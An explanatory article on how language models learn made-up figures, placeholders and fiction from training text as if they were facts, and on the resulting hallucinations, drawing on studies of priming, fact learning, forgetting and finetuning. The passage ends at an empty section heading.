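# How language models absorb worked examples, hypothetical figures and fiction as if they were facts

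## Why a training example does not say whether it is true

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates a probability for every word that might come next, adds one of those words, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They can answer factual questions because their developers trained them on vast amounts of text from books, web pages and computer code. Much of that text is not meant as fact. Textbook writers make up shops to teach multiplication, novelists make up wars, and programmers write a dummy name where the reader should put a real one. Human readers mostly separate such material from fact without noticing. Language models do so less reliably, and can answer a sincere question with a detail that somebody made up for an exercise or a story.

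A model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A vocabulary might hold 32,000 of them. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate probabilities for the next one, and the calculation depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these weights. Anything a model retains from a document takes the form of small changes spread across the weights, with no label giving the document's title, author or purpose.

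In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Finetuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. The objective usually stays the same. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes supervised finetuning as the same next-token prediction on less text of higher quality.

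### What the loss counts

At each position in a training text, the software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. It adds up the results in a single number, the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The loss for a text is a sum over its tokens, and pretraining lowers the average of this sum over the whole corpus, as *PretrainRL* (2026) explains. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each batch of texts, the software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

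The formula contains only the text and the model's probabilities for it, so it has no term for whether a sentence is true or whether its author meant it. It scores a sentence from a physics handbook the same way as a sentence from a hoax. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also points out that pretraining text has no true-or-false labels and provides only positive examples of fluent language.

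Truth can still matter indirectly. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, a model that detects the first can better predict the next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example: after a text calls the moon landing a hoax, a continuation about the flat Earth becomes more likely. The paper tests for such clustering in news articles where annotators had marked each event as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2% of the mentions were marked as certain not to have happened, and two mentions from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. The label is only a rough proxy for falsehood, since an article can truthfully report that something did not happen. In the paper's small artificial model, however, training produced an internal signal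 that clearly separated true from false sequences, because the signal lowered the loss on the following token.

In that artificial world, the "true" attribute of a subject was the one that appeared with it most often. By that standard, a made-up figure would count as true if enough writers repeated it.

Later training can give a more direct signal of truth, because developers usually add a stage that rewards outputs a grader prefers, and a grader can check facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests weaken this signal by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

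### A bakery that does not exist

An arithmetic exercise might include the line "Suppose a bakery sells 120 loaves a day at $4 each." The bakery is imaginary, and both numbers are illustrative figures, chosen to show how a calculation works rather than to report a measurement. The word "suppose" is a marker, which shows the reader that what follows is an example, a supposition or a story.

Ideally, the model learns from this line only that 120 is a likely number after "suppose", a bakery and other signs of an exercise. Training would then raise p(120 | "Suppose a bakery sells") and leave the probability of 120 in a report on the baking trade unchanged. The loss allows this because it conditions on every preceding token, including "suppose".

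The difficulty lies in how the update travels. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, works out how a training step on one text changes the model's predictions on another. To a good approximation,

change in log-probabilities elsewhere ≈ − η · A · K · G

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the training text. If the model gave 120 a probability of 0.01, G pushes 120 up with a strength of 0.99 and pushes every other number down in proportion to its own probability. K measures the similarity of the two texts, meaning how much the model's predictions on them depend on the same weights in the same way. A is a correction that keeps the probabilities adding up to one, and η is the step size.

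Now a user asks, "How many loaves does a bakery sell in a day?" The question lacks "suppose" and the price, but it shares the bakery, the loaves, the selling and the day, so K is unlikely to be zero. The step that raised 120 in the exercise can therefore raise it here too, by a smaller amount, and nothing in the exercise prevents this. The correction has to come from other texts that give different numbers for real bakeries. With unlimited text of both sorts, the model would learn to tell the two settings apart, but Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution exactly would require a prohibitive amount of data. Even a perfect match would only reproduce what usually follows such a question in the corpus. If the web holds few bakers' sales records and many arithmetic exercises, the answer may well be a number from an exercise.

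*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives the closest measurement of how much this happens in practice. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords, and then trained other language models on one text at a time. One text ended by linking the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, of polluted water and of human skin. The researchers call this spread priming, and they measured it as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. Priming was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries.

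In the study, the text took one of the eight places in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. No single web page gets such concentrated exposure in pretraining, although three presentations were enough for the pattern to show when they were spaced more widely. Of the eight properties that the researchers measured beforehand, the keyword's improbability best predicted priming, and there was very little priming when the keyword's probability was above about one in a thousand. A round, unremarkable 120 in a sum about loaves may well be more probable than that, so one bakery exercise should do far less damage than one text about a vermilion hurricane. The models were small, however, and Sun and colleagues could not explain why keyword probability predicts priming.

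Ren reports a related effect in finetuning. As small models trained on thousands of questions and answers, their confidence in one question's answer as a reply to a different question kept rising. Ren hypothesizes that this may explain why a model asked for Python code imports a function called "fscore" from a library that has no such function. People use the word casually in tutorials and forums, and the model may then reproduce it as code.

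### Kinds of text that nobody vouches for

The bakery is one case of a wider class. What varies most within it is where the marker stands, if there is one.

| Kind of text | Instance | Usual place of the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figures and placeholders | A sample invoice; a code module named "your_module" | Often nowhere: the reader infers it from the setting |
| Worked examples | The bakery | The same sentence, or a heading such as "Exercise 4" |
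| Hypothetical scenarios | A runaway trolley in an ethics seminar | The opening line, with "imagine" or "if" |
| Fiction | Sherlock Holmes living at 221B Baker Street | The cover or the title page |
| Satire and hoaxes | A spoof news report; a forged diary | For satire, the name of the outlet; for a hoax, nowhere |
| Machine-written text with invented details | A generated biography of a person who never lived | Usually nowhere |

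A hoax fits the class awkwardly because a hoaxer, unlike a novelist, asserts the claim and hopes readers will believe it. Hoaxes are grouped with fiction here because the training loss is computed the same way for both. Machine-written text is also an awkward fit, because a program may have filled in a date or a name that no person ever considered.

The distance between a claim and the words that mark it as hypothetical or fictional also matters. "Suppose" is three words away from the 120, close enough to affect the prediction. Only the title page identifies a novel as fiction, and training software splits long documents into pieces of limited length. A chapter from the middle of the book can therefore go through training with no sign, except its style, that it comes from a novel.

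### Three routes into an answer

When a chatbot states a made-up figure as fact, the figure may have come from the prompt, a search tool, or the model's weights. Each source needs a different remedy, and evidence about one is often little help in understanding the others.

Information in the prompt, which researchers call in-context information, is the easiest to study because an experimenter can change a word and see how the answer changes. Current models do respond to markers there. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which sounds absurd if meant sincerely. In one version, a speaker asserts the sentence. In the other, a pupil reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second half as a comment. The models accepted the sentence far more often in the worksheet version,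 by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points. The models therefore largely distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud. Their written reasoning suggests that they did so partly by recalling a famous puzzle, Moore's paradox, which some of them named in more than 89% of cases. This falls some way short of a general ability to tell who is vouching for a claim, and the experiment tested only text in the prompt.

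A search tool also works through the prompt, by adding the text of a fetched page to the user's question. But the user did not write that text and may never look at it, and the fault may lie with the search engine's choice of page. Anyone checking whether a wrong answer came from a fetched page needs the record of what the tool returned. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three wrong titles. They addressed this possibility by noting that none of the systems had searched the web.

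The remaining route is through the weights. Out-of-context reasoning is the use of information that the model learned in training and that is not in the prompt. Researchers cannot read this information from the weights as they would read a prompt, so they infer it in one of two ways.

Some researchers plant a claim in the training data and later look for it in the model's answers. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about imaginary things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model. They were studying how models learn facts, and fiction worked as well as fact, with the advantage that the model could not have been trained on it before. Because the experimenters control what goes in, they know what caused a change in the answers.

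Other researchers start from a wrong answer and search the training data for it. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) collected package names that eight models had used in their code but that do not exist in the public Python index. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of these names appeared in the text searched. Some, such as "your_module", "my_class" and "your_project_directory", look like placeholders that the model took literally. These matches are suggestive and come from ordinary use, with no planted claims, but they are weaker evidence of cause, because a name can occur in the training data and still have reached the answer another way. Only OLMo's developers had published their training data, so for the Llama and GPT models the researchers searched public collections that resemble what the developers may have used.

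A false answer alone does not show that a model absorbed a falsehood from its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained on an error-free corpus would still produce errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Similarly, when Ravichander and colleagues asked models about famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, the models described the meetings, although the two names rarely occurred together in any training document.

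### What it means for a model to "believe" something

Papers on this subject often say that a model "believes" a claim, meaning that it behaves as if the claim were true, with no assumption about an inner life. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) counts as a belief any proposition that the model treats as true, correct or not, and distinguishes beliefs that appeared in the training data from those the model infers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, acknowledges that the term is debatable and looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions.

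In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether "belief" is a useful shorthand for describing models. They gave each model 16 different questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in three settings: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the result of a social science experiment. If a model acts on a belief, then one hidden number, inferred from some of its responses, should predict the rest. For highly capable models, this number predicted the other responses well, putting outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. For weaker models, the predictions were markedly worse. All the cases were in the prompt, so the result supports the concept of belief but doesn't show how a claim from training becomes one.

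*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful standard for judging whether a model treats a claim from its training as true. The paper tests whether the model uses the claim in indirectly related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles that for true statements, as measured by simple classifiers called truth probes. One of the false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F), and one of the tasks was to write software for a smart oven.

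By the same standard, a model that completes the bakery exercise with 120 has only learned the pattern of such exercises. If it assumes 120 loaves is the normal output when a real baker asks how much flour to order, it believes the figure by that standard. Many cases fall between these two. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

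## How a repeated statement becomes stored knowledge

After one training step on the bakery exercise, a model is slightly more likely to write 120 after similar words. Before it can give 120 as an answer, such increases must add up faster than later training reduces them, and the model must be able to produce the number when a question is worded differently from the exercise.

### What one exposure adds

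In 2024, Chang and colleagues followed the first of these processes step by step. They took saved copies of OLMo from partway through its pretraining and resumed training on the original data, changing only one thing: they inserted 120 encyclopedia-style passages, written by GPT-4, about people and institutions that do not exist. They inserted forty of the passages ten times word for word, at intervals of 100 steps, another forty ten times with new wording each time, and the last forty only once. Each step covered about four million tokens, so a passage was a tiny part of the training text.

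The researchers tested what the model had learned by giving it 1,800 sentences with the endings removed and recording the log-probability it assigned to each correct ending. A third of the sentences came straight from the passages, a third were paraphrases, and a third required the model to combine details from several sentences. One of the last kind, about the imaginary government of Mars, had to be completed with the name of the moon that had signed an agreement with it.

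The researchers tracked two quantities. Effectivity is how much log-probability rises from just before an exposure to its peak in the next 50 steps. Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains a given number of steps after the last of these peaks.

The log-probability jumped after every exposure and then fell. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for sentences that combined its details. The first exposure added the most, and later ones added roughly equal amounts. A model with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. But a copy of OLMo trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion, so more training does not seem to help a model pick up a new claim faster. Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities and did not check when the model would start writing the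 claim in its own answers.

### How the gain fades

Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. If R is retainability and t is the number of steps since the last peak, the measurements fit

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the larger OLMo model, *a* was between 0.14 and 0.26. At 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its original gain between step 10 and step 100, and another quarter between step 100 and step 1,000. For copied sentences at the middle stage of pretraining, if the line is extended to zero, the gain disappears after about 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. This is a long extrapolation, since the researchers followed the passages for only about 1,500 steps after the last insertion. With batches a sixteenth as large, the estimate fell to about 3 billion tokens.

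Word-for-word repetition produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing, even on the reworded test sentences, but those gains usually faded faster. By the end of the measurements, the two methods had produced about the same result. Paraphrasing also nearly closed the gap between copied and reworded sentences. It did not always slow forgetting compared with repetition, and at the latest stage of pretraining it did so only for copied sentences.

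Chang and colleagues inferred a learnability threshold from these curves. If exposures to a claim are so far apart that the gain from one disappears before the next, the model never learns the claim, however long training lasts. They offered this as a hypothesis for why models learn popular facts but miss obscure ones.

### An invented example of a claim that outruns forgetting

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model initially gives a claimed answer a probability of 0.001. Each exposure adds 0.6 to the log-probability, which multiplies the probability by about 1.8. Each gain then fades separately by the formula above, with a = 0.25, so that half of it is left after 100 steps, a quarter after 1,000 and nothing after 10,000.

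If the claim appears every 100 steps, 0.30 of the first gain remains just before the second exposure. Just before the third, 0.30 remains from the second exposure and 0.25 from the first, for a total of 0.55. After ten exposures the total is about 2.0, and the claim's probability has risen to 0.0075. After a hundred the total is 6.3, and the claim is more probable than all other answers combined. After that, the total stays level because the oldest gains run out as fast as new ones are added.

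| Interval between exposures | Gain left just before the next exposure, after 100 exposures | Probability of the claimed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 6.3 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.52 | 0.0017 |
| 10,000 steps | 0 | 0.001 |

Every row has the same number of exposures, and only the spacing differs. The calculation simplifies real training, where gains interact and must shrink as the probability nears one. It still shows why a model can repeat one claim but barely learn another that appears one-tenth as often.

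The number of repetitions needed to learn a fact depends on the model and the data. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports results for models with 360 million weights whose pretraining data included invented facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

### Learning the typical answer before the particular one

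Repetition alone does not explain how a model connects a detail with the right person or thing. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How do language models learn facts?*, using small models trained only on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. They tested the models on each person with sentence patterns they had not used for that person in training, so a model could not succeed by reciting a sentence.

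The models learned in three phases. At first, they picked up how common each city or university was overall and gave much the same predictions for everyone. Their performance then stopped improving for a long stretch. They began to attach particular details to particular people only after this plateau. Ten times as many people made the plateau about six and a half times as long.

During the plateau, the models were forming the connections that lead from a name to the details stored under it. These connections depend on attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it calculates the next one. An early attention layer combines the parts of a name. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then work roughly like a lookup table, and a late attention layer retrieves the detail needed to continue the sentence. Until that late layer has learned to do this, a wrong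 guess about someone's home city produces a correction that is spread over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the name.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training new models with attention patterns copied from various stages of an earlier model's training. The new models learned faster with patterns from late in the plateau, and had no plateau with patterns copied after it ended. Patterns from the very start of training were worse than untrained ones, probably because they focused on the words for the type of detail, such as "birthplace", rather than the name.

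The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data much more often than others. The models built the route sooner, but then learned about the rarer people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave the best results. The models had only about 44 million weights outside their vocabulary tables, and Zucchet and colleagues could only speculate that ordinary text produces similar plateaus.

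For illustrative figures, the first phase may matter as much as the last. A price that recurs in many exercises could shape a model's estimate of what such things usually cost, even if the model never links that price to a particular shop.

### Knowing a fact and reciting a passage

A model can reproduce a passage perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of texts built to test these two abilities separately. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 events, including one about a sound-absorbing moat at Lake Ypsilon. GPT-4o then expanded each event into a fact sheet and turned that into 15 documents styled as ordinary web pages: news stories, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, company manuals and blog posts. It also wrote 7,500 questions. The researchers discarded duplicates and any question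 that GPT-4o could answer without the documents, which left 3,036.

They then trained Llama and Gemma models on batches of about 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. With enough repetition, the models could complete the invented documents word for word. Before that, in fewer than five passes through the documents, the models went through a period when they also got better at predicting related documents that the researchers had held back. With the bare fact sheets, there was almost no such period. The models memorised the sheets quickly, but this training helped least with the questions. The comparison is imperfect because there were far fewer sheets than documents and each sheet was repeated much more often.

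One control in the study changes how its other results should be read. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on two-thirds of the events and tested it on all of them with four-option questions. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on events it had seen and from 30.5% to 43.4% on events it hadn't, so seeing the relevant documents accounts for only about half a percentage point of the improvement. Training on web text alone brought no improvement, so the invented documents did cause the rise, but mostly by teaching the model what answers in this collection tend to look like. Weak options contributed to the rise. For example, "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and the model learned to rank it lower. Without the held-back events, the researchers could easily have mistaken the whole improvement for knowledge of the facts.

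Other experiments give clearer evidence that variety helps. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, finetuned Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10°C. Some models saw the same statement repeated in two formats, and others saw 24 varied examples. The first group could often state the fact but failed to apply it, for instance when asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The researchers scored answers separately for containing the fact and for resolving the question. The gap between the two scores was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Eight times as much repetition did not consistently improve performance on the harder questions.

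Whether a model can produce a fact it was trained on also depends on the form of the question. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models trained on facts written only as statements almost never produced them when a prompt asked for them in the form of a list. Writing 5% of the training facts in the forms used for requests raised the success rate from zero to 38%, even though none of those facts were among the ones tested. The same number of ordinary paraphrases raised it to only 0.3%. In *The Cost of Compression* (2026), reworded questions started to fail before direct ones as the number of injected facts grew.

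A made-up figure can be stored in a model's weights without appearing in its answers. It is most likely to appear when the training text contained it in many contexts and the user's request resembles those the model has learned to answer.

### False answers that arrive with the knowledge

As soon as the models trained by Zucchet and colleagues began to recall details about people they had seen in training, they also began to produce hallucinations, which are confident but false answers, about people they had not seen. During the plateau, a model asked about an unseen person gave each possible answer a probability based on how common that answer was. Afterwards, it responded as if it had stored details about that person. It was less confident than it was about people it had seen, but still far more confident than it should have been.

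When finetuning on biographies of new people began, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, well before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly helped.

The same thing happens with real facts in larger models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues finetuned Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, reproducing a result Gekhman had reported in 2024. The model's accuracy on a separate set of questions it could answer before finetuning peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

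They then looked for the cause by inventing places and assigning them to countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. A million new facts about places with realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million about places with random codes cut it by at most 4. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may put Milan there too. According to the researchers, the effect on Milan is proportional to the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two names, which plays a role similar to the similarity term K in Ren's formula.

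Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also found that the damage spreads more to similar tasks, but they measured similarity by the wording of whole tasks. After models were trained on unfamiliar facts, their accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording and by 6 to 7 points on tasks with different wording. Similarity in meaning made little difference. This supports the expectation that a bakery exercise can affect the answer to a sincere question about bakeries.

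The studies differ on where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that models paid less attention to the name in the question after learning new facts, and that holding attention steady reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns changed little, and they reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs mainly in the feed-forward layers. Training only those layers caused almost all the usual damage, whereas training only the attention layers caused very little and taught the model almost none of the new facts. Part of the disagreement may arise because Dang and colleagues used a model trained on familiar facts as their baseline, and such training itself strengthens attention to names.

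A model that fails to recall a fact may still store it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts collapsed during finetuning on new ones and then returned, although the training data never repeated the old facts. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty invented facts into a model one after another. The model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when it learned from repeated statements, and 46% when it learned from varied examples. Yet the facts on which it failed every question kept a median of 69% of their original gain in log-probability. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact that the model had learned later.

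### A stock figure and a figure that appears once

Many textbooks explain compound interest with $1,000 invested at 5%. This example has most of the features that helped models retain facts in the experiments. It appears often, so what a model learns from it has little time to fade, and each author words the problem differently. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, but differently worded problems that share a number would remain. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) suggests that the familiarity of savings accounts also helps. In its experiments on further pretraining, how often a name had appeared earlier was the best predictor of whether a model would learn anything new about it. The model may still learn only that 5% is usual in interest problems, which is correct. Repetition makes the figure easy to recall, but it doesn't determine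 whether the model will also give that figure when someone asks what banks pay.

If only one exercise ever mentions the bakery's 120 loaves, a model should mostly forget them. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) placed single copies of documents in the training of OLMo 2 models, tracked the traces they left, and found that later training overwrote most of the traces. Measuring only at the end of training would have hidden this, because early documents had by then left about as strong a trace as late ones. The late documents were more recent, but they arrived when the training software was making smaller adjustments, and the two effects happened to cancel out.

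Models also seem to retain exact numbers less reliably than the stories around them. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on misleading posts about a bushfire season, some of which gave a count of 183 arson arrests. Asked about the fires, the models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral posts, but the number they gave varied from answer to answer. The effect also varied across three training runs, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12. By analogy, a model that had read about the bakery once might keep a faint association between bakeries and daily output in the low hundreds, but not the exact figure of 120.

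### Why these experiments use made-up facts

Invented facts let the researchers control exactly how often each one appears in training, but the method works only if models learn them the way they learn real ones. The training loss gives no reason to expect a difference, and the Bergadena experiment is direct evidence that models keep little separation between the two. If models stored invented places separately, learning about them would not have affected the models' knowledge of Milan.

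The same assumption makes these studies relevant to fiction and worked examples, because it means that a model can store a statement in its weights even if the statement is untrue. But the passages carried few signs that they were untrue. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for text plausible enough to make a reader believe it, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues told their model to avoid the word "fictional" and the usual themes of science fiction. Some clues remained, such as a government of Mars in the year 6678, but OLMo learned its details anyway. Neither team trained on the same passage with and without a marker, so their results cannot show how much a nearby "suppose" would have weakened the learning. The results apply most directly to unmarked text, such as a hoax, a generated biography or a chapter from the middle of a realistic novel.

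## When example numbers come back as real ones

Numbers are easier to check than stories. If a model's summary of a document contains an amount that the document does not, the model either calculated it or got it from somewhere else. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) applied this check to models finetuned to write about company finances and found invented amounts in most of their summaries.

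### Summaries with invented revenue

Li and Liu started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion weights that could already follow instructions. They prepared three kinds of training data. About 1,000 examples of financial language were requests for a summary of a text, its key points or its risks. Another 500 examples were questions and answers about accounting and finance, and 2,000 were calculation exercises, such as working out a profit margin from a table. The calculation exercises are the most similar to the bakery sum. They trained one copy of the model only on the financial language and another on all three kinds.

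Li and Liu then gave each model 240 short texts to summarise. They constructed 160 of them for the test and took 80 from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to their regulator. Half of the texts contained absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars, and the rest contained none, although some of those had percentages.

The researchers counted three kinds of invented quantities, grouped by how easy they are to detect. Overt inventions include a currency, as in "USD 1.3 billion", so software can find them by looking for currency signs. Covert-explicit inventions are amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". Covert-implicit inventions suggest a quantity without stating an amount, as in "maintained stable debt levels".

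| Training data | Examples | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial language | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Financial language, larger set | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Language, questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for overt inventions in the last model, but the table gives 90.8%, which matches the detailed count of 218 out of 240 summaries.

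Most of the original model's 5.4% is a measuring error. Fourteen of its 15 flagged summaries were of real filings that contained amounts, and when Li and Liu checked, they found that the model had copied genuine dollar amounts, which their software mistook for inventions. (Fifteen of 240 is 6.3%; the paper's figures for this model differ slightly from table to table.) The 17.9% has a similar explanation, since the model had mostly repeated statements from the text. The software also missed 1% of overt inventions and 47% of covert-explicit ones, compared with the judgements of two human annotators.

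Mistaking copied amounts for invented ones could inflate the finetuned models' rates too. The texts without amounts give a cleaner comparison because they contain nothing to copy. The original model added a currency amount to one of its 120 summaries of these texts. The model trained on financial language added one to 96.7% of its summaries, and the model trained on all three kinds of data added one to 90.0%.

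Li and Liu conclude that the questions and calculation exercises made the problem worse, because the overall rate rose from 82.5% to 90.8%. Their breakdown by type of text makes this less certain. The rate rose only on constructed texts with amounts, from 58.8% to 95.0%. It fell on real filings, from 90% to 70% for those without amounts and from 90% to 85% for those with amounts.

The model trained on all three kinds had also seen 3.5 times as many examples, which could have affected the result. To check this, Li and Liu trained another copy on 3,500 examples of financial language alone. Its overt rate was 64.6%, lower than with 1,000 examples, so more training data does not by itself explain the rise. But on constructed texts this copy tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventions. Li and Liu accept that this lowered its rate, yet they treat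 the 26-point gap between this copy and the model trained on all three kinds as unaffected. That can't be right, because lowering the baseline widens the gap.

The calculation exercises did teach some arithmetic. A copy trained on them alone came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 calculation questions, while the original model did so on none. Knowing when to leave a figure out is a separate skill, though. Li and Liu suggest that the financial examples taught the models that a professional summary usually contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and that the models supplied these whether or not the text did. Scores from an automatic grader fit this account. After training on financial language, the model's lists of key points improved from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5, while its summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6.

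### Stock values and where they come from

One of the real filings said that a company's data-centre revenue had risen by 142% in a year but gave no amounts. The original model's summary repeated the 142%. The summary from the model trained on financial language instead gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million. The summary from the model trained on all three kinds of data gave the same revenue, with growth of 11% and cash flow of USD 1011 million.

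The same amounts appeared in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" was in 37% of the summaries by the model trained on financial language and 2% of those by the model trained on all three kinds. "USD 1011 million" was in 50% of the second model's summaries and none of the first's. Li and Liu call this template injection, meaning that a model inserts a memorised stock value into an answer regardless of the input. Neither amount appeared in any of the original model's summaries, so the finetuning must have introduced them.

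The most frequent phrase on Li and Liu's list, "operating cash flow of USD", appeared in 97% of one model's summaries and 80% of the other's. Some texts did report a cash flow, so the phrase is not always a sign of invention. For the constructed texts with amounts, all 80 of the first model's summaries contained a phrase from the list, but the software found an invented currency amount in only 47.

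Li and Liu describe the stock values as memorised, but they did not trace them to the training set and leave the question of where the models learned them to future work. They have published the code that generated their synthetic data, so other researchers could investigate.

Until someone does, another explanation is possible. Suppose the training summaries contained a thousand different revenue figures, each appearing once. A model might memorise none of them and learn only which digits are common in each position. Mistral writes numbers one digit at a time, and Li and Liu set their models to always output the most likely next token. If the text gave no amount, such a model would write the most common first digit, then the digit that most often follows it, and so on. It would produce the same figure every time, even if no training example contained that figure. The stock amounts include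 1011, 1033, 1038 and 1111 million, and this process might produce their many ones, zeros and threes. This would resemble what Zucchet and colleagues saw in the first phase of training, when their models had learned how common each city was but could not connect cities with people.

Searching the training examples for the stock values would help distinguish the two explanations. So would sampling at random from the models' likely tokens, since a memorised amount should keep coming back, while one built from common digits should vary. The answer affects how to fix such a model, because deleting the example that contains "USD 3.3 billion" would help only if such an example exists.

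### Sample values in a chatbot's answers

Dummy values were turning up in chatbot answers several years earlier. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion weights. They generated 100,000 questions for each of four kinds of personal detail, such as "What's your phone number?" Software then searched the replies for anything in the right format and compared most of what it found with Gopher's training data.

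| Detail | Replies containing one | Different values | Values also in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| US social security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |

Of the 32 social security numbers that were in the training data, 31 appeared to be fake, including 123-45-6789, an obvious dummy of the kind people put on specimen forms. The matching email addresses included john.smith@gmail.com. Only one reply contained a home address, "1234 main street", which also looks like a dummy.

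Sample values therefore explain nearly all the social security numbers that matched the training data, but those were only a small part of the numbers the chatbot wrote. For the other 793, the chatbot had learned the format and filled it with new digits.

A model can also take a real number from its training text and attach it to the wrong thing. About 200 of the matching phone numbers belonged to helplines, such as those for suicide prevention or poison control, and the chatbot sometimes gave them in the wrong context. It gave a hospital's number as its own. When a phone number occurred fewer than 100 times in the training data, the chatbot almost always gave it in the wrong context.

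The experiment provides little evidence about whether the chatbot would have given a dummy number as a particular person's real one. Many of the questions were about the chatbot itself, which has no social security number, so 123-45-6789 was arguably one of the less harmful replies it could give. As with the placeholder package names that Ravichander and colleagues found, a match in the training text is only weak evidence of where a value came from.

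### The same kind of value, copied from the prompt

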